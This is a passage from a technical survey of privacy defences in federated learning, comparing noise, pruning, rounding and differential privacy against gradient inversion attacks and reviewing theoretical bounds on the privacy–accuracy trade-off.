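3. Keep the two end levels, and keep each of the others with probability $\theta$.
4. Round stochastically between the nearest kept levels on either side of the entry.

Suppose the entry is 0.3 and $\theta = 0.5$. If the client keeps −2, 0 and 2, it sends 2 with probability 0.15 and 0 with probability 0.85. If it keeps only the end levels, it sends 2 with probability 0.575 and −2 with probability 0.425. The average is 0.3 either way. Any entry can now produce any level, so the observer cannot rule out any entry. The client has to extend the range because an entry of $c$ would otherwise equal the top level and always round to it.

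Youn and colleagues proved that a single entry has $\delta = 0$ and

$$\varepsilon \le \ln\left(2(1-\theta)^2\left(1 + \frac{c}{\Delta}\right)\right) + r \ln\frac{1}{1-\theta}.$$

More levels weaken the guarantee, and a wider range strengthens it. In the example, the bound is 3.5, but the exact value is 2.5, because an entry of 1 is 12 times as likely as an entry of −1 to be rounded to the level 1, and $\ln 12 \approx 2.5$. The guarantee reduces precision. The variance for an entry of 0.3 is 1.26, six times the 0.21 of ordinary stochastic rounding with the same spacing.

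This $\varepsilon$ covers only one of the millions of entries a client sends. Simply adding up 2.5 for each of a ResNet-18's 11.2 million entries gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 28 million. A meaningful guarantee for the whole gradient needs far more randomness in each entry, and many clients to average out the resulting noise. Youn and colleagues leave the theory for whole gradients to future work.

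### Whether private rounding costs less than noise

Youn and colleagues tested their method with 16 levels on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. The method gave higher accuracy and a stronger privacy guarantee than the Poisson binomial mechanism, an earlier private quantizer, but lower accuracy than training without privacy. The two quantizers' guarantees became similar as the number of clients grew. The experiment did not include a comparison with Gaussian noise, so we can't tell from it whether private rounding is better than adding noise at the same $\varepsilon$.

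For a single entry, random rounding differs little from ordinary noise. Laplacian noise, a standard way to get a guarantee with $\delta = 0$, has a variance of 1.30 at the $\varepsilon$ of the five-level example. The variance of random rounding is between 0.88 and 1.27, depending on the entry. This similarity may not hold for a whole gradient, where Gaussian noise has an advantage because the amount needed depends on the gradient's total length instead of the range of every entry.

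A client can also add Gaussian noise and then round stochastically to fixed levels. The $\varepsilon$ stays the same, because processing an already private result can't make it less private. If the noise has variance 1 and the levels are 1 apart, rounding adds about 0.17 to the variance on average. The client saves bandwidth and loses slightly more accuracy than with noise alone. Youn and colleagues' approach avoids this extra loss by counting the randomness of the rounding towards the guarantee, but the guarantee still requires randomness.

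Other methods round first and then add integer noise. In *D2P-Fed* (2020), rounding reduces communication and discrete Gaussian noise provides the privacy. *Privacy-Aware Randomized Quantization via Linear Programming* (2024) describes another kind of discrete noise, the Skellam mechanism, as performing about as well as continuous Gaussian noise. These methods are therefore known to reduce communication, but not to preserve more accuracy at the same $\varepsilon$. Integer noise also suits the cryptographic protocols that add up clients' updates, because those protocols work on integers.

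## What studies comparing the perturbations found

Noise, pruning and rounding are hard to rank from separate experiments, because each experiment had its own model, data and attack. In studies that test several of them under the same conditions, stronger settings generally protect more but reduce accuracy more. These studies reach different conclusions about whether a setting that reduces accuracy only slightly protects enough, largely because they use different attacks, training conditions and definitions of a leak.

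### Pruning, noise and combined defences

In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), Huang, Gupta and colleagues tested pruning and two methods that disguise the training images. MixUp blends each image with several others, and InstaHide also flips the signs of random pixels. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked the gradients of 50 images with Geiping and colleagues' method. The attacker knew the labels and, for blended images, which images each blend contained and in what proportions.

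Zhu and colleagues' 2019 results had suggested that removing 70% of the gradient entries was enough to stop the attack. Huang and colleagues could still recognise the reconstructed pictures after 90% of the entries were removed. They estimated that stopping the attack would require pruning at least 99.9% of the entries, which lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%.

Combining defences worked better. With 90% pruning and InstaHide, the reconstructions were almost unrecognisable in batches of 32, and the model was 2.5 points more accurate than with 99.9% pruning alone. Pruning with MixUp had nearly the same average LPIPS as 99.9% pruning and almost eight points more accuracy, but its best-reconstructed image was much closer to the original, so a client was still exposed despite the good average.

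Huang and colleagues did not test noise or rounding. In 2022, *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* compared noise with pruning, using a small network and FEMNIST's handwritten characters. Each client held 50 images and went through them ten times in batches of five, for a total of 100 local steps. The researchers set each defence to reduce accuracy by about one point and then by about four, so the defences can be compared at a similar loss of accuracy.

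| Dataset | Defence | Accuracy | Leakage* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.37% | 0.45 (0.18) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% pruned | 90.57% | 0.52 (0.31) |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% pruned | 83.58% | 0.63 (0.54) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% pruned, with MixUp | 91.37% | 0.62 (0.37) |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% pruned, with InstaHide | 86.10% | 0.73 (0.65) |
| FEMNIST | None | 70.09% | 65.5% |
| FEMNIST | Gaussian noise, 0.01 | 68.91% | 48.0% |
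| FEMNIST | Gaussian noise, 0.03 | 66.14% | 17.2% |
| FEMNIST | Laplacian noise, 0.01 | 68.88% | 38.9% |
| FEMNIST | Laplacian noise, 0.02 | 65.94% | 19.0% |
| FEMNIST | 20% pruned at random | 68.84% | 51.5% |
| FEMNIST | 50% pruned at random | 66.62% | 27.6% |

*The CIFAR-10 figures are average LPIPS scores in batches of 32, with the score for the best-reconstructed image in brackets. A lower LPIPS score means more leakage. The FEMNIST figures are the share of images recovered.

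On FEMNIST, noise protected more than random pruning at a similar loss of accuracy. Laplacian and Gaussian noise performed similarly, with Laplacian ahead at the light setting and Gaussian slightly ahead at the heavy one. No setting combined a small loss of accuracy with strong protection, since the attacker still recovered at least 39% of the images when accuracy fell by about one point. The comparison doesn't cover top-k pruning, which loses less accuracy than random pruning.

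### Opposite conclusions about cheap defences

Yue et al. and Du et al. tested similar defences and reached opposite conclusions. In Yue et al.'s main tests, clients trained LeNet, a small network, on 128 by 128 pixel ImageNet photographs in batches of 16, making five passes over the data before each update. The attack recovered recognisable pictures from gradients rounded to 3 bits and from gradients with 95% of entries removed.

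It also worked when clients sent only signs. In place of the sign of the dummy gradient $g'$, which gives the search no direction, Yue and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth curve that runs from −1 to 1:

$$\min \; \| \tanh(g') - \mathrm{sign}(g) \|^2$$

The correct picture still doesn't score zero, but the search can now identify which changes move the dummy gradient towards the right signs. The recovered pictures had lost contrast, but the main objects and much of the background were visible.

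Yue and colleagues also attacked gradients after clients had clipped them and added noise. The quality of the reconstructed images fell gradually as the noise grew. Some of the image's structure was still visible when the noise had 100 times the power of the gradient, but by then the model's accuracy had dropped severely.

Du and colleagues simulated 100 clients training a ResNet-18 or a Swin transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tried several strengths of rounding, sparsification, clipping and noise against three attacks, including Yue and colleagues', and reported the best setting of each defence. Rounding worked best. With 2-bit gradients, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 lost at most 5% of its accuracy and the attacks failed. Clipping had almost no effect on the attacks even when it significantly reduced accuracy. Du and colleagues concluded that clients can easily defend themselves with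 simple processing that many systems already use to save bandwidth.

That conclusion depends on two thresholds that Du and colleagues chose. They counted an attack as failed if the average LPIPS was above 0.1, and a loss of accuracy as acceptable if it was no more than 30%. Few people would deploy a model that had lost 30% of its accuracy, and a loss of about that size made strong noise look useless in the 2019 tests. A defence can therefore count as acceptable in this comparison without being practical, although the 2-bit result is well within the limit.

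The LPIPS line matters even more. These are the scores of Yue and colleagues' attack in Du and colleagues' tests:

| Model and data | Rounding | Sparsification | Clipping | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.155 | 0.182 | 0.177 | 0.229 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.165 |
| Swin, CIFAR-10 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.112 | 0.190 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.186 |

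By the 0.1 standard, the attack still beat clipping on CIFAR-100 with both models and sparsification with the Swin transformer. The 2-bit case passed by only 0.017. Yue and colleagues presented an LPIPS of about 0.2 as a good reconstruction, so nearly every score in the table would count as a success for their attack. Huang and colleagues still recognised pictures at 90% pruning, where the average LPIPS was between 0.35 and 0.52, depending on the batch size. The three studies used pictures of different sizes, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but no single cut-off for a successful attack fits all three.

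The clipping results also suggest that the CIFAR-10 tests are uninformative. If clipping barely hinders attacks, the attack should have scored almost as well against clipping as against no defence, yet it failed against clipping on CIFAR-10 with both models. It may therefore have failed on undefended CIFAR-10 gradients too, in which case its failure against rounding or noise is weak evidence that those defences work.

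Du and colleagues attribute the contradiction to Yue and colleagues' lack of a practical federated setting. Local training can't be the reason, because Yue and colleagues' clients made five passes over their data, while Du and colleagues' victim took a single local step on ten images, a choice they made to help the attacker. More likely reasons are the different networks and images, and an attacker whose clean-up tool was trained on the same dataset the victims' photographs came from.

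Yue and colleagues' successful attack refutes the claim that rounding or sparsification protects data in general, but it doesn't show that a client in Du and colleagues' system is in danger. Du and colleagues measured how three existing attacks perform on small pictures, so a client who relies on their result is assuming that the next attack won't be much better.

### Training conditions that change the leakage

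A larger batch can protect images more than a defence does. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the average LPIPS without a defence rose from 0.19 for a single image to 0.45 for a batch of 16. Removing 95% of the gradient entries of a single image raised it only to 0.42. Tests on large batches can therefore overstate how much protection a defence adds.

Large batches don't protect every image equally. In Huang and colleagues' undefended batches of 32, the best image scored 0.18 and the average was 0.45. When Yue and colleagues attacked a batch of 128, the 16 best reconstructions were informative and the 16 worst were almost unrecognisable. These results contrast with Du and colleagues' argument that an average score is sufficient because the images in a batch are usually reconstructed about equally well.

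Du and colleagues' generator-based attack on batches of 100 had an average LPIPS of 0.132, which they class as a failure, but it recovered the most vulnerable image 8.75% of the time. A small risk per round can add up. If a client faced the 8.75% risk independently in ten rounds, the chance of at least one leak would be about 60%. This is only a rough illustration, because real rounds aren't independent and later ones tend to leak less.

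The effect of local steps depends on whether the attacker accounts for them. In Du and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, LPIPS passed 0.1 after three or four small batches, whether or not the attacker knew how the client had divided its data. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* recovered 65.5% of a client's characters after 100 steps. Its attack simulates the client's whole training run on dummy images and adjusts them until the simulated run ends at the weights the client sent. It also uses the fact that every pass goes through the same images in a different order:

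$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}}$$

The first term compares the simulated update with the real one. The second combines the dummy images within each pass in a way that ignores their order, then compares the results across passes. An older attack that treated the whole update as one gradient recovered only 8.3%. Keeping the number of passes secret weakened the attack a little. When the client had made five passes and the attacker assumed 10, 25 or 50, recovery fell from 63.1% to between 51% and 56%.

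The tests used handwritten characters, which are easier to recover than photographs, and a learning rate of only 0.004, so the weights may not have moved far in 100 steps. Other FedAvg updates may leak less. Still, the result shows that local steps seem protective partly because some attacks don't account for them.

Gradients also leak more early in training. Du and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers over 100 rounds. For VGG-11, a classifier with 11 layers, the PSNR of the reconstructed images stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. They found that as a network learns, small changes to an image change its gradient more abruptly, so the attacker's search is more likely to get stuck. How much leakage falls during training also depends on the attack. On FEMNIST, the full attack recovered 65.5% of the images in round 1 and 38.4% in round 11. Without the term that compares passes,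 recovery fell from 50.6% to 7.4% over the same rounds.

An attacker who follows a client throughout training can pick the best round. Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield (2024), in *FEDLAD*, propose a score for the whole run, the recovery consistency index. It averages the LPIPS values $R_0, \dots, R_N$ from attacks at evenly spaced points in training:

$$\mathrm{RCI} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{R_0 + R_N}{2} + \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} R_t\right)$$

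The index is fairer than a score from one conveniently chosen round, but it can hide a serious leak. If LPIPS is 0.05 at the start, 0.30 halfway and 0.50 at the end, the index is 0.29, even though the attacker gets an almost perfect copy at the start. The lowest LPIPS of any round should appear next to the index.

The timing of leakage matters for the trade-off because fixed noise reduces accuracy most late in training. A client could add more noise in early rounds, when gradients leak most, and less in later ones. This schedule would need testing against an attack designed for trained networks, since better attacks may recover more from late-round gradients.

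### Architecture and the attacker's knowledge

Du and colleagues found that leakage also depends on parts of the network's design that weren't chosen for privacy. Skip connections, which many networks have, carry a layer's input past the layer and give the gradient a more direct route back to the picture. Cutting any one of them in a ResNet made reconstruction clearly worse, especially if the connection was near the input. Shrinking the filters in a small convolutional network from three pixels wide to one also made reconstruction worse, raising LPIPS from 0.004 to 0.151.

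In their test on GoogLeNet, another image classifier, the attacker reconstructed images more accurately by matching only one block near the input, which holds 2.27% of the weights, than by matching the whole gradient (LPIPS of 0.088 versus 0.205). The smaller target was easier to match. Pruning most of a gradient may therefore not hinder the attacker if the informative part survives.

Architecture doesn't always make a visible difference. Yue and colleagues obtained similar-looking pictures from LeNet, VGG-7 and ResNet-18. They had removed batch normalisation, a layer that has complicated many comparisons, from all three networks. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's inputs using their mean and variance in the current batch. Huang and colleagues noticed that Geiping and colleagues' software gave the attacker these statistics for the private batch, which clients don't need to share.

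When Huang and colleagues made the attacker estimate the batch statistics, reconstructions of small pictures lost detail and the reconstruction of a single ImageNet photograph became unrecognisable. Withholding the labels also weakened the attack. An attacker can work out the label of a single image from the last layer, but this is harder in a large CIFAR-10 batch, where many images share a label. These findings suggest that keeping batch statistics private is an easy precaution for clients. They also mean that a defence tested against an attacker without the statistics may fail if the system sends them along with the gradients.

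An image prior can change the result just as much. The attack by Yue and colleagues searches over a smaller picture, then cleans up the image with a network trained to restore damaged ImageNet photographs. When they tested the two steps separately, neither worked well. Using both improved LPIPS from 0.7 to 0.2 and cut the search from 10,000 iterations to about 100. The gradients were the same in each case, so the difference came entirely from the attacker's method and outside knowledge.

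### Pixels and meaning

The pixel scores don't always reflect how much private information a reconstructed picture reveals. Yue and colleagues showed this with a second version of their attack, which takes a blurry reconstruction and searches a generator's outputs for a realistic picture that resembles it. For one private photograph of a robin, this version produced a picture of a different robin with a similar posture, size and colouring, in a similar season.

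| Robin photograph | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Shared tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack, blurry copy | 20.8 dB | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Second attack, realistic copy | 15.3 dB | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The last column compares the tags, such as "bird", "beak" or "morning", that a separate network assigns to each picture. The score is the number of tags two pictures share divided by the number of distinct tags across both lists. If each picture has four tags and they share three, there are five distinct tags and the score is 0.6. The realistic copy was worse on all three image measures but shared more of the original's tags.

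Some of this agreement would arise even if the gradients revealed nothing, because the attacker knows the label and the generator starts with a picture of the same kind. Generated pictures scored about 0.25 when compared with random photographs from the same class. The attack also failed on crowded scenes. The faces it generated did not reveal who the people were, so a high tag score does not necessarily mean that someone could be identified.

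The right score depends on what information needs to stay private. It might be whether a doctor can see the tumour in a medical scan, or whether anyone can read the name in a photograph of a document. SSIM and LPIPS are useful for comparing defences on the same pictures, but they don't measure whether a particular piece of information is safe.

### How a weak attack makes a defence look free

If a defence lowers accuracy by one point and an attack then recovers nothing, the defence may not be the reason, because the attack might have failed without it. Yue and colleagues found that, in their setting, the attack by Geiping and colleagues failed even on raw gradients. On a plot of accuracy against leakage, training with no defence therefore appeared where an ideal defence would, with high accuracy and low leakage.

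An attack that works well on undefended gradients can still be a poor test of a defence. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* included a version of its attack that used one set of dummy images for all ten passes instead of a separate set for each. Without a defence, this simpler version recovered 59.9% of the images, close to the full attack's 65.5%. With Gaussian noise of 0.03, it recovered 2.8%, while the full attack recovered 17.2%. A researcher with only the simpler version would have concluded that the noise gave nearly complete protection while reducing accuracy by four points.

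An adaptive attack, which is designed around the defence, is a fairer test. As Yue and colleagues recount, Balunović and colleagues showed in 2022 how to get around Soteria, a defence that perturbs the network's internal representation of the image at one layer. The perturbation affects only that layer, so an attacker can ignore it and match the rest of the gradient. Earlier tests had compared the whole gradient, including the part the client had perturbed.

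In *Learning to Invert*, Wu and colleagues used a more general method, a trained network. The attacker applies the victim's defence to the training gradients, so the network learns the defence's effects from examples. The attacker does not need to design a separate counter-attack for each kind of rounding or pruning, but must retrain the network for each new model or defence.

### A test on gradients from simulated robots

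The most recent comparison, from September 2026, uses a trained attacker of this kind but doesn't train it on defended gradients. In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn by trial and error to navigate simulated rooms. At each step, an agent sees a camera image, chooses one of five actions and sends a gradient to the server. Their attack, TRACE, uses a network with about 2.3 billion weights to reconstruct both the image and the action.

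Consecutive camera images look alike, so each gradient helps an attacker reconstruct the images that follow. In one test, using eight steps instead of one raised the average PSNR of the reconstructions from 12.9 to 18.7 decibels. The choice of attack mattered again. On the same undefended gradients, Zhu and colleagues' 2019 method reached only 5.5 decibels and identified 17% of the actions, about the same as random guessing.

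Bhujel and colleagues then tested four defences on agents trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C.

| Defence | Image SSIM, PPO | Actions recovered, PPO | Actions recovered, A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Largest 10% of entries kept | 0.62 | 99.9% | 89.0% |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.62 | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| 4-bit rounding | 0.42 | 37.9% | 50.2% |
| 2-bit rounding | 0.38 | 19.4% | 41.4% |
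| Noise, 0.1 | 0.44 | 59.9% | 64.1% |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 10$ | 0.35 | 21.4% | 27.4% |
| DP-SGD, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 0.35 | 17.6% | 24.5% |

Pruning barely hindered the attack, even though the attacker hadn't prepared for it, probably because the attacker's network relies on the large gradient entries, which pruning leaves unchanged. Rounding worked much better at 4 bits or fewer. At 2 bits, the attacker did no better than chance at recovering PPO agents' actions, but it still recovered 41% of A2C agents' actions. DP-SGD came closest to stopping the attack on both types of agent.

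The results may overstate how well rounding protects against attack, because the attacker had trained only on clean gradients. Bhujel and colleagues also prove that an attacker can often find the action without a trained network. The last layer has one group of weights for each action. If the chosen action turned out better than expected, the gradient entries in its group sum to a negative number and those in each other group sum to a positive one; the signs are reversed if it turned out worse. Stochastic rounding keeps these sums correct on average, so an attacker who used them directly, or who trained on rounded gradients, might recover more.

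The DP-SGD results don't show the value of $\varepsilon$ at which protection begins. The image score is the same at $\varepsilon = 10$ as at $\varepsilon = 1$, so the attack had already failed at the weakest guarantee tested. Testing larger values would find that point, and they are also the most likely to preserve the agents' performance.

Bhujel and colleagues compared only how much protection the defences gave. They did not measure whether the agents could still learn to navigate under any of them, so their results include no trade-off curve. An agent trained on 2-bit gradients might navigate almost as well as before, or it might never reach its target.

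### What a trade-off study should report

A useful study measures accuracy and leakage on the same model and data at each strength of the defence. Yue and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 but leakage on ImageNet, because their attacker's clean-up network had already used ImageNet's training pictures. This was a reasonable way to avoid an unfair overlap, but each point on their plot combines accuracy on one task with leakage on another. A useful study should also report how similar the clients' data were, since noise reduces accuracy less when the data are similar.

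Researchers should test each defence at several strengths, including one weak enough for the attack to succeed and one strong enough to stop it. Du and colleagues reported only the best setting, which does not show how quickly protection disappears when a client chooses a slightly different one. Researchers comparing two defences should match them on accuracy or leakage, as *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* did. They should also repeat training runs, because the two heavy noise settings in that paper differ by only 0.2 points of accuracy.

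For every defence, the study should give the results of the attack on undefended gradients and of an attack adapted to that defence. Adapting the attack means at least retuning its search. For pruning it also means using the positions of the zeros, and for rounding it means allowing for the width of each level. The study should also state what the attacker knows about labels, batch statistics, local training and similar data, as well as the batch size, the number of local steps and the training round. If a defence is said to provide differential privacy, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ should cover the whole training run, and the study should state whether the guarantee protects one example or one client.

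Studies should report the average leakage score with the score of the most exposed image and, where possible, a test of whether the reconstruction reveals the actual secret. Raw scores are more useful than a count of successes because readers can apply their own cut-off. Since a gradient doesn't record the order of the images in a batch, researchers must pair each reconstruction with an original before scoring it. Baglin and colleagues pair them using LPIPS instead of PSNR, because an object that has shifted by a few pixels can have a poor PSNR and still be easy to recognise.

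Baglin and colleagues checked four influential older attack papers and found that none had measured how much computation its attack needed or run the attack inside a working federated system. Only one had reported all four of the common image scores. Computing time matters because a slow attack threatens far fewer people than a fast one. In Bhujel and colleagues' tests, the search-based attacks took roughly 40 seconds per image and TRACE took a few milliseconds. But TRACE first needs hours of training on several data-centre processors, which a fair figure would include.

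## What theory proves about the trade-off

Theorists have proved that differential privacy must reduce accuracy on some problems, and that a model which can't memorize individual examples does worse on rare cases. They haven't proved that every defence must reduce accuracy. One theorem about federated learning that seems to show this relies on an assumption that already includes the loss of accuracy.

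### A no-free-lunch theorem for federated learning

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, consider an honest-but-curious attacker who has some beliefs about a client's data and revises them after reading the client's update. They define privacy leakage as the distance between the attacker's beliefs before and after. If $P$ and $Q$ are two sets of probabilities and $M$ is their average, the distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

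$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \frac12\sum P\ln\frac{P}{M} + \frac12\sum Q\ln\frac{Q}{M}$$

Suppose the attacker thinks two pictures are equally likely to be the private one. If the update changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the leakage is 0.32. If the update makes the attacker certain which picture is private, the leakage is 0.46. The largest possible value is 0.83, which occurs when the attacker's beliefs before and after the update don't overlap.

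Utility loss, $\varepsilon_u$, is the average utility of the final model without protection minus its average utility with protection. The theorem is

$$C_1 \le \varepsilon_p + C_2\,\varepsilon_u,$$

where $\varepsilon_p$ is the average leakage with the defence and $C_1$ is the average leakage without it. If a defence makes $\varepsilon_p$ smaller than $C_1$, there must be some utility loss to make up the difference. The larger $C_2$ is, the smaller that loss can be.

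The proof uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The proof has three steps:

1. By the triangle inequality, $C_1$ is at most $\varepsilon_p$ plus the distance between the attacker's beliefs after a protected update and after a raw one.
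2. That extra distance is at most $\frac12(e^{2\xi}-1)$ times the total variation distance between raw and protected updates. Here $e^{\xi}$ is the largest factor by which any update can raise or lower the probability of any possible dataset.
3. The utility loss is at least $\Delta/2$ times the total variation distance between the final models with and without protection. The constant $\Delta$ comes from an assumption about how good protected models can be.

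Combining these steps gives

$$C_2 = \frac{\gamma\,(e^{2\xi}-1)}{4\Delta}.$$

The factor $\gamma$ compares how much the defence changes the clients' updates with how much it changes the combined model. It equals 1 when there is only one client. The printed value of $C_2$ seems to be an error, because the paper's own derivation gives a value four times as large.

The attacker in this proof interprets a protected update as if it were raw, so the attack isn't adaptive. Noise could make such an attacker confident in the wrong picture, which would also count as leakage under the definition.

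### The assumption behind the theorem

Zhang and colleagues define $\Delta$ by assuming that the probability of a protected model coming within $\Delta$ of the best possible utility is at most half the total variation distance between protected and unprotected models. That distance can't exceed 1, so at least half of the protected models must lose more than $\Delta$ in utility. The proof also assumes that training without protection reaches the best possible utility.

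The average utility loss is then at least $\Delta/2$, however much privacy the defence provides. If $\Delta$ is 0.05, or five points of accuracy, the assumptions alone imply a loss of at least 2.5 points. *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning* (2022), which adds efficiency to the trade-off, repeats the assumption and notes that it excludes cases where utility is constant and most parameters are near-optimal. Large neural networks may be close to such a case, since many different weights can work about equally well.

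The theorem itself guarantees far less than its assumptions do. Take one client, $\Delta = 0.05$ and $\xi = 5$, so that an update can change the probability of a dataset by a factor of at most 148. Then

$$C_2 = \frac{e^{10}-1}{4 \times 0.05} \approx 110{,}000.$$

Since $C_1$ is at most 0.83, a defence that stopped all leakage would have a guaranteed minimum utility loss of less than 0.00001, or one test answer in 100,000. With the corrected constant, this minimum is a quarter as large.

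For one client, the corrected inequality doesn't limit leakage. The assumptions make $\varepsilon_u$ at least $\Delta/2$, so $C_2\,\varepsilon_u$ is at least $\frac12(e^{2\xi}-1)$, which is at least $\xi$. Since $C_1$ is at most $\xi/2$, the inequality holds for any $\varepsilon_p$, including zero.

The guarantee is even weaker for real gradients because $\xi$ is usually much larger than 5. If an update lets an attacker pick out one picture from a million equally likely ones, $\xi$ is at least 13.8 and $C_2$ is at least 5 trillion. A gradient computed from a fixed batch without randomness rules out every dataset that would have produced a different gradient, which makes $\xi$ infinite and the guaranteed loss zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite $\xi$ implies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2\xi$, so the theorem's constant is finite only when the raw updates are already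 private to some degree.

The constants $\Delta$ and $\gamma$ also depend on the defence. Adding more noise changes $C_2$, so the inequality doesn't give one trade-off curve for all defences, or even for one defence at different strengths.

### Encryption and secret sharing

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. Zhang and colleagues show that the leakage is zero if the server doesn't have the key, and they conclude from the theorem that the utility loss is at least $C_1/C_2$. But this loss is measured for the server, which can't decrypt the model. Clients who have the key can decrypt the model and use it as usual.

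If the clients judge utility instead, both the leakage to the server and the utility loss can be close to zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the decrypted model is near-optimal, which violates the theorem's assumption. The leakage is this low only for attackers with limited computing power, since the encrypted message still depends on the data.

In secret sharing, a client splits each number into random shares, such as 3 into 10 and −7, and gives them to different parties. Each party adds up the shares it receives from all the clients, and these totals add up to the correct sum. The combined model is the same as without protection, so Zhang and colleagues find a utility loss of exactly zero.

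Zhang and colleagues' lower bound on leakage for secret sharing is uninformative at realistic values. If $\xi = 5$ and the random shares spread one entry over a range ten times as wide as before, the bound is about −9,900, but leakage can never be negative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that secret sharing has no continuous trade-off between privacy and utility. Steps 1 and 2 of their proof still apply, so a client must change its messages to hide anything from this attacker. Step 3 fails because the changes cancel before they reach the model.

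### What differential privacy must cost

Differential privacy allows stronger proofs because it defines protection without reference to a particular attack. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) studies models with a convex loss, which means training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. It assumes that each example's loss changes by at most 1 when the weights move by 1, and that the weights stay within a region of diameter 1.

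For $m$ weights, $N$ examples and $\delta$ well below $1/N$, they proved that every $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private algorithm has some dataset on which its average training loss exceeds the minimum by at least about

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon N}\right).$$

The exact bound includes a constant factor, and the algorithm exceeds the minimum by this amount with probability at least one third. Bassily and colleagues state the bounds for the total loss over all examples; dividing them by $N$ gives bounds on the average loss.

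| Type of loss | Extra loss, small $\delta$ allowed | Extra loss, $\delta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | $\sqrt m/(\varepsilon N)$ | $m/(\varepsilon N)$ |
| Strongly convex | $m/(\varepsilon^2N^2)$ | $m^2/(\varepsilon^2N^2)$ |

With a million examples, 10,000 weights and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound for convex losses is $10^{-4}$, or $10^{-2}$ if $\delta = 0$. Strong convexity lowers these bounds to $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-4}$, respectively.

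The proof uses a simple learning problem in which each example is a list of $m$ entries, all equal to $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$, and the best weights point in the direction of the examples' sum. Bassily and colleagues choose datasets in which the examples nearly cancel, leaving a sum of length about $\sqrt m/\varepsilon$. To hide one example, an algorithm needs noise of roughly $1/\varepsilon$ in each entry, for a total length of about $\sqrt m/\varepsilon$. The noise is then as large as the sum, so the algorithm can't reliably find the sum's direction. The result also applies to algorithms that don't add noise this way, because the proof uses a general limit on how accurately any private algorithm can compute averages.

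Bassily and colleagues also found a noisy gradient method that matches the convex bound for small $\delta$, apart from logarithmic factors. In these problems, the extra loss from privacy therefore shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Keeping that loss constant takes about twice as much data if $\varepsilon$ is halved or the number of weights is quadrupled.

### The cost of not trusting the server

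The central bounds above assume that somebody trustworthy holds the data and releases only a private result. Under local differential privacy, each client randomizes its own message before anyone else sees it. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, require that for any two possible records $x$ and $x'$, and any set $S$ of messages,

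$$\Pr[\text{message in } S \mid x] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{message in } S \mid x'].$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who has to choose between two equally likely records will be wrong at least 27% of the time. The same randomness makes it hard to learn about the population. Duchi and colleagues proved that, for $\varepsilon$ below 1, the messages from $N$ people are worth at most about $\varepsilon^2N$ raw records when estimating a single quantity. For many problems with $m$ quantities, the effective number of records falls to about

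$$\frac{\varepsilon^2N}{m}.$$

Suppose a million people each hold a list of 100 numbers with a total length of at most 1, and a researcher wants the population average with $\varepsilon = 1$. Locally private messages from a million people are worth about 10,000 raw records. The typical errors, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are:

| Source of error | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling people at random | $1/\sqrt N$ | 0.001 |
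| Privacy with a trusted server, small $\delta$ allowed | $\sqrt m/(\varepsilon N)$ | 0.00001 |
| Privacy with a trusted server, $\delta = 0$ | $m/(\varepsilon N)$ | 0.0001 |
| Privacy without a trusted server | $\sqrt{m/(\varepsilon^2N)}$ | 0.01 |

With a trusted server (the central setting), privacy adds much less error than random sampling does. Without one (the local setting), the error from privacy is ten times the sampling error, and reducing it to 0.001 would take 100 million people. To keep the same error from privacy, halving $\varepsilon$ requires four times as many people in the local setting but only twice as many in the central one.

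Privacy can reduce accuracy even more when nothing limits the size of a single value. Duchi and colleagues considered estimating the mean of one such quantity with variance at most 1. The squared error shrinks like $1/N$ without privacy, but only like $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon^2N}$ with local privacy. For a million people and $\varepsilon = 1$, these rates are 0.000001 and 0.001.

Lower bounds also help researchers tell when they could replace a mechanism with a better one. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) estimated rates of drug use from private reports. Its optimal mechanism had about a fifth of the mean squared error of standard Laplacian noise, with the same privacy guarantee and similar computing needs. The accuracy lost under one kind of noise may therefore be more than the privacy guarantee requires.

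### Why the formulas don't predict a neural network's accuracy

Neural networks break several assumptions behind the convex bounds. Their losses aren't convex, and their weights don't have to stay in a small region. If the loss can change by up to $L$ per unit of movement and the region has diameter $R$, the convex bounds are multiplied by $LR$, which is hard to know for a real network.

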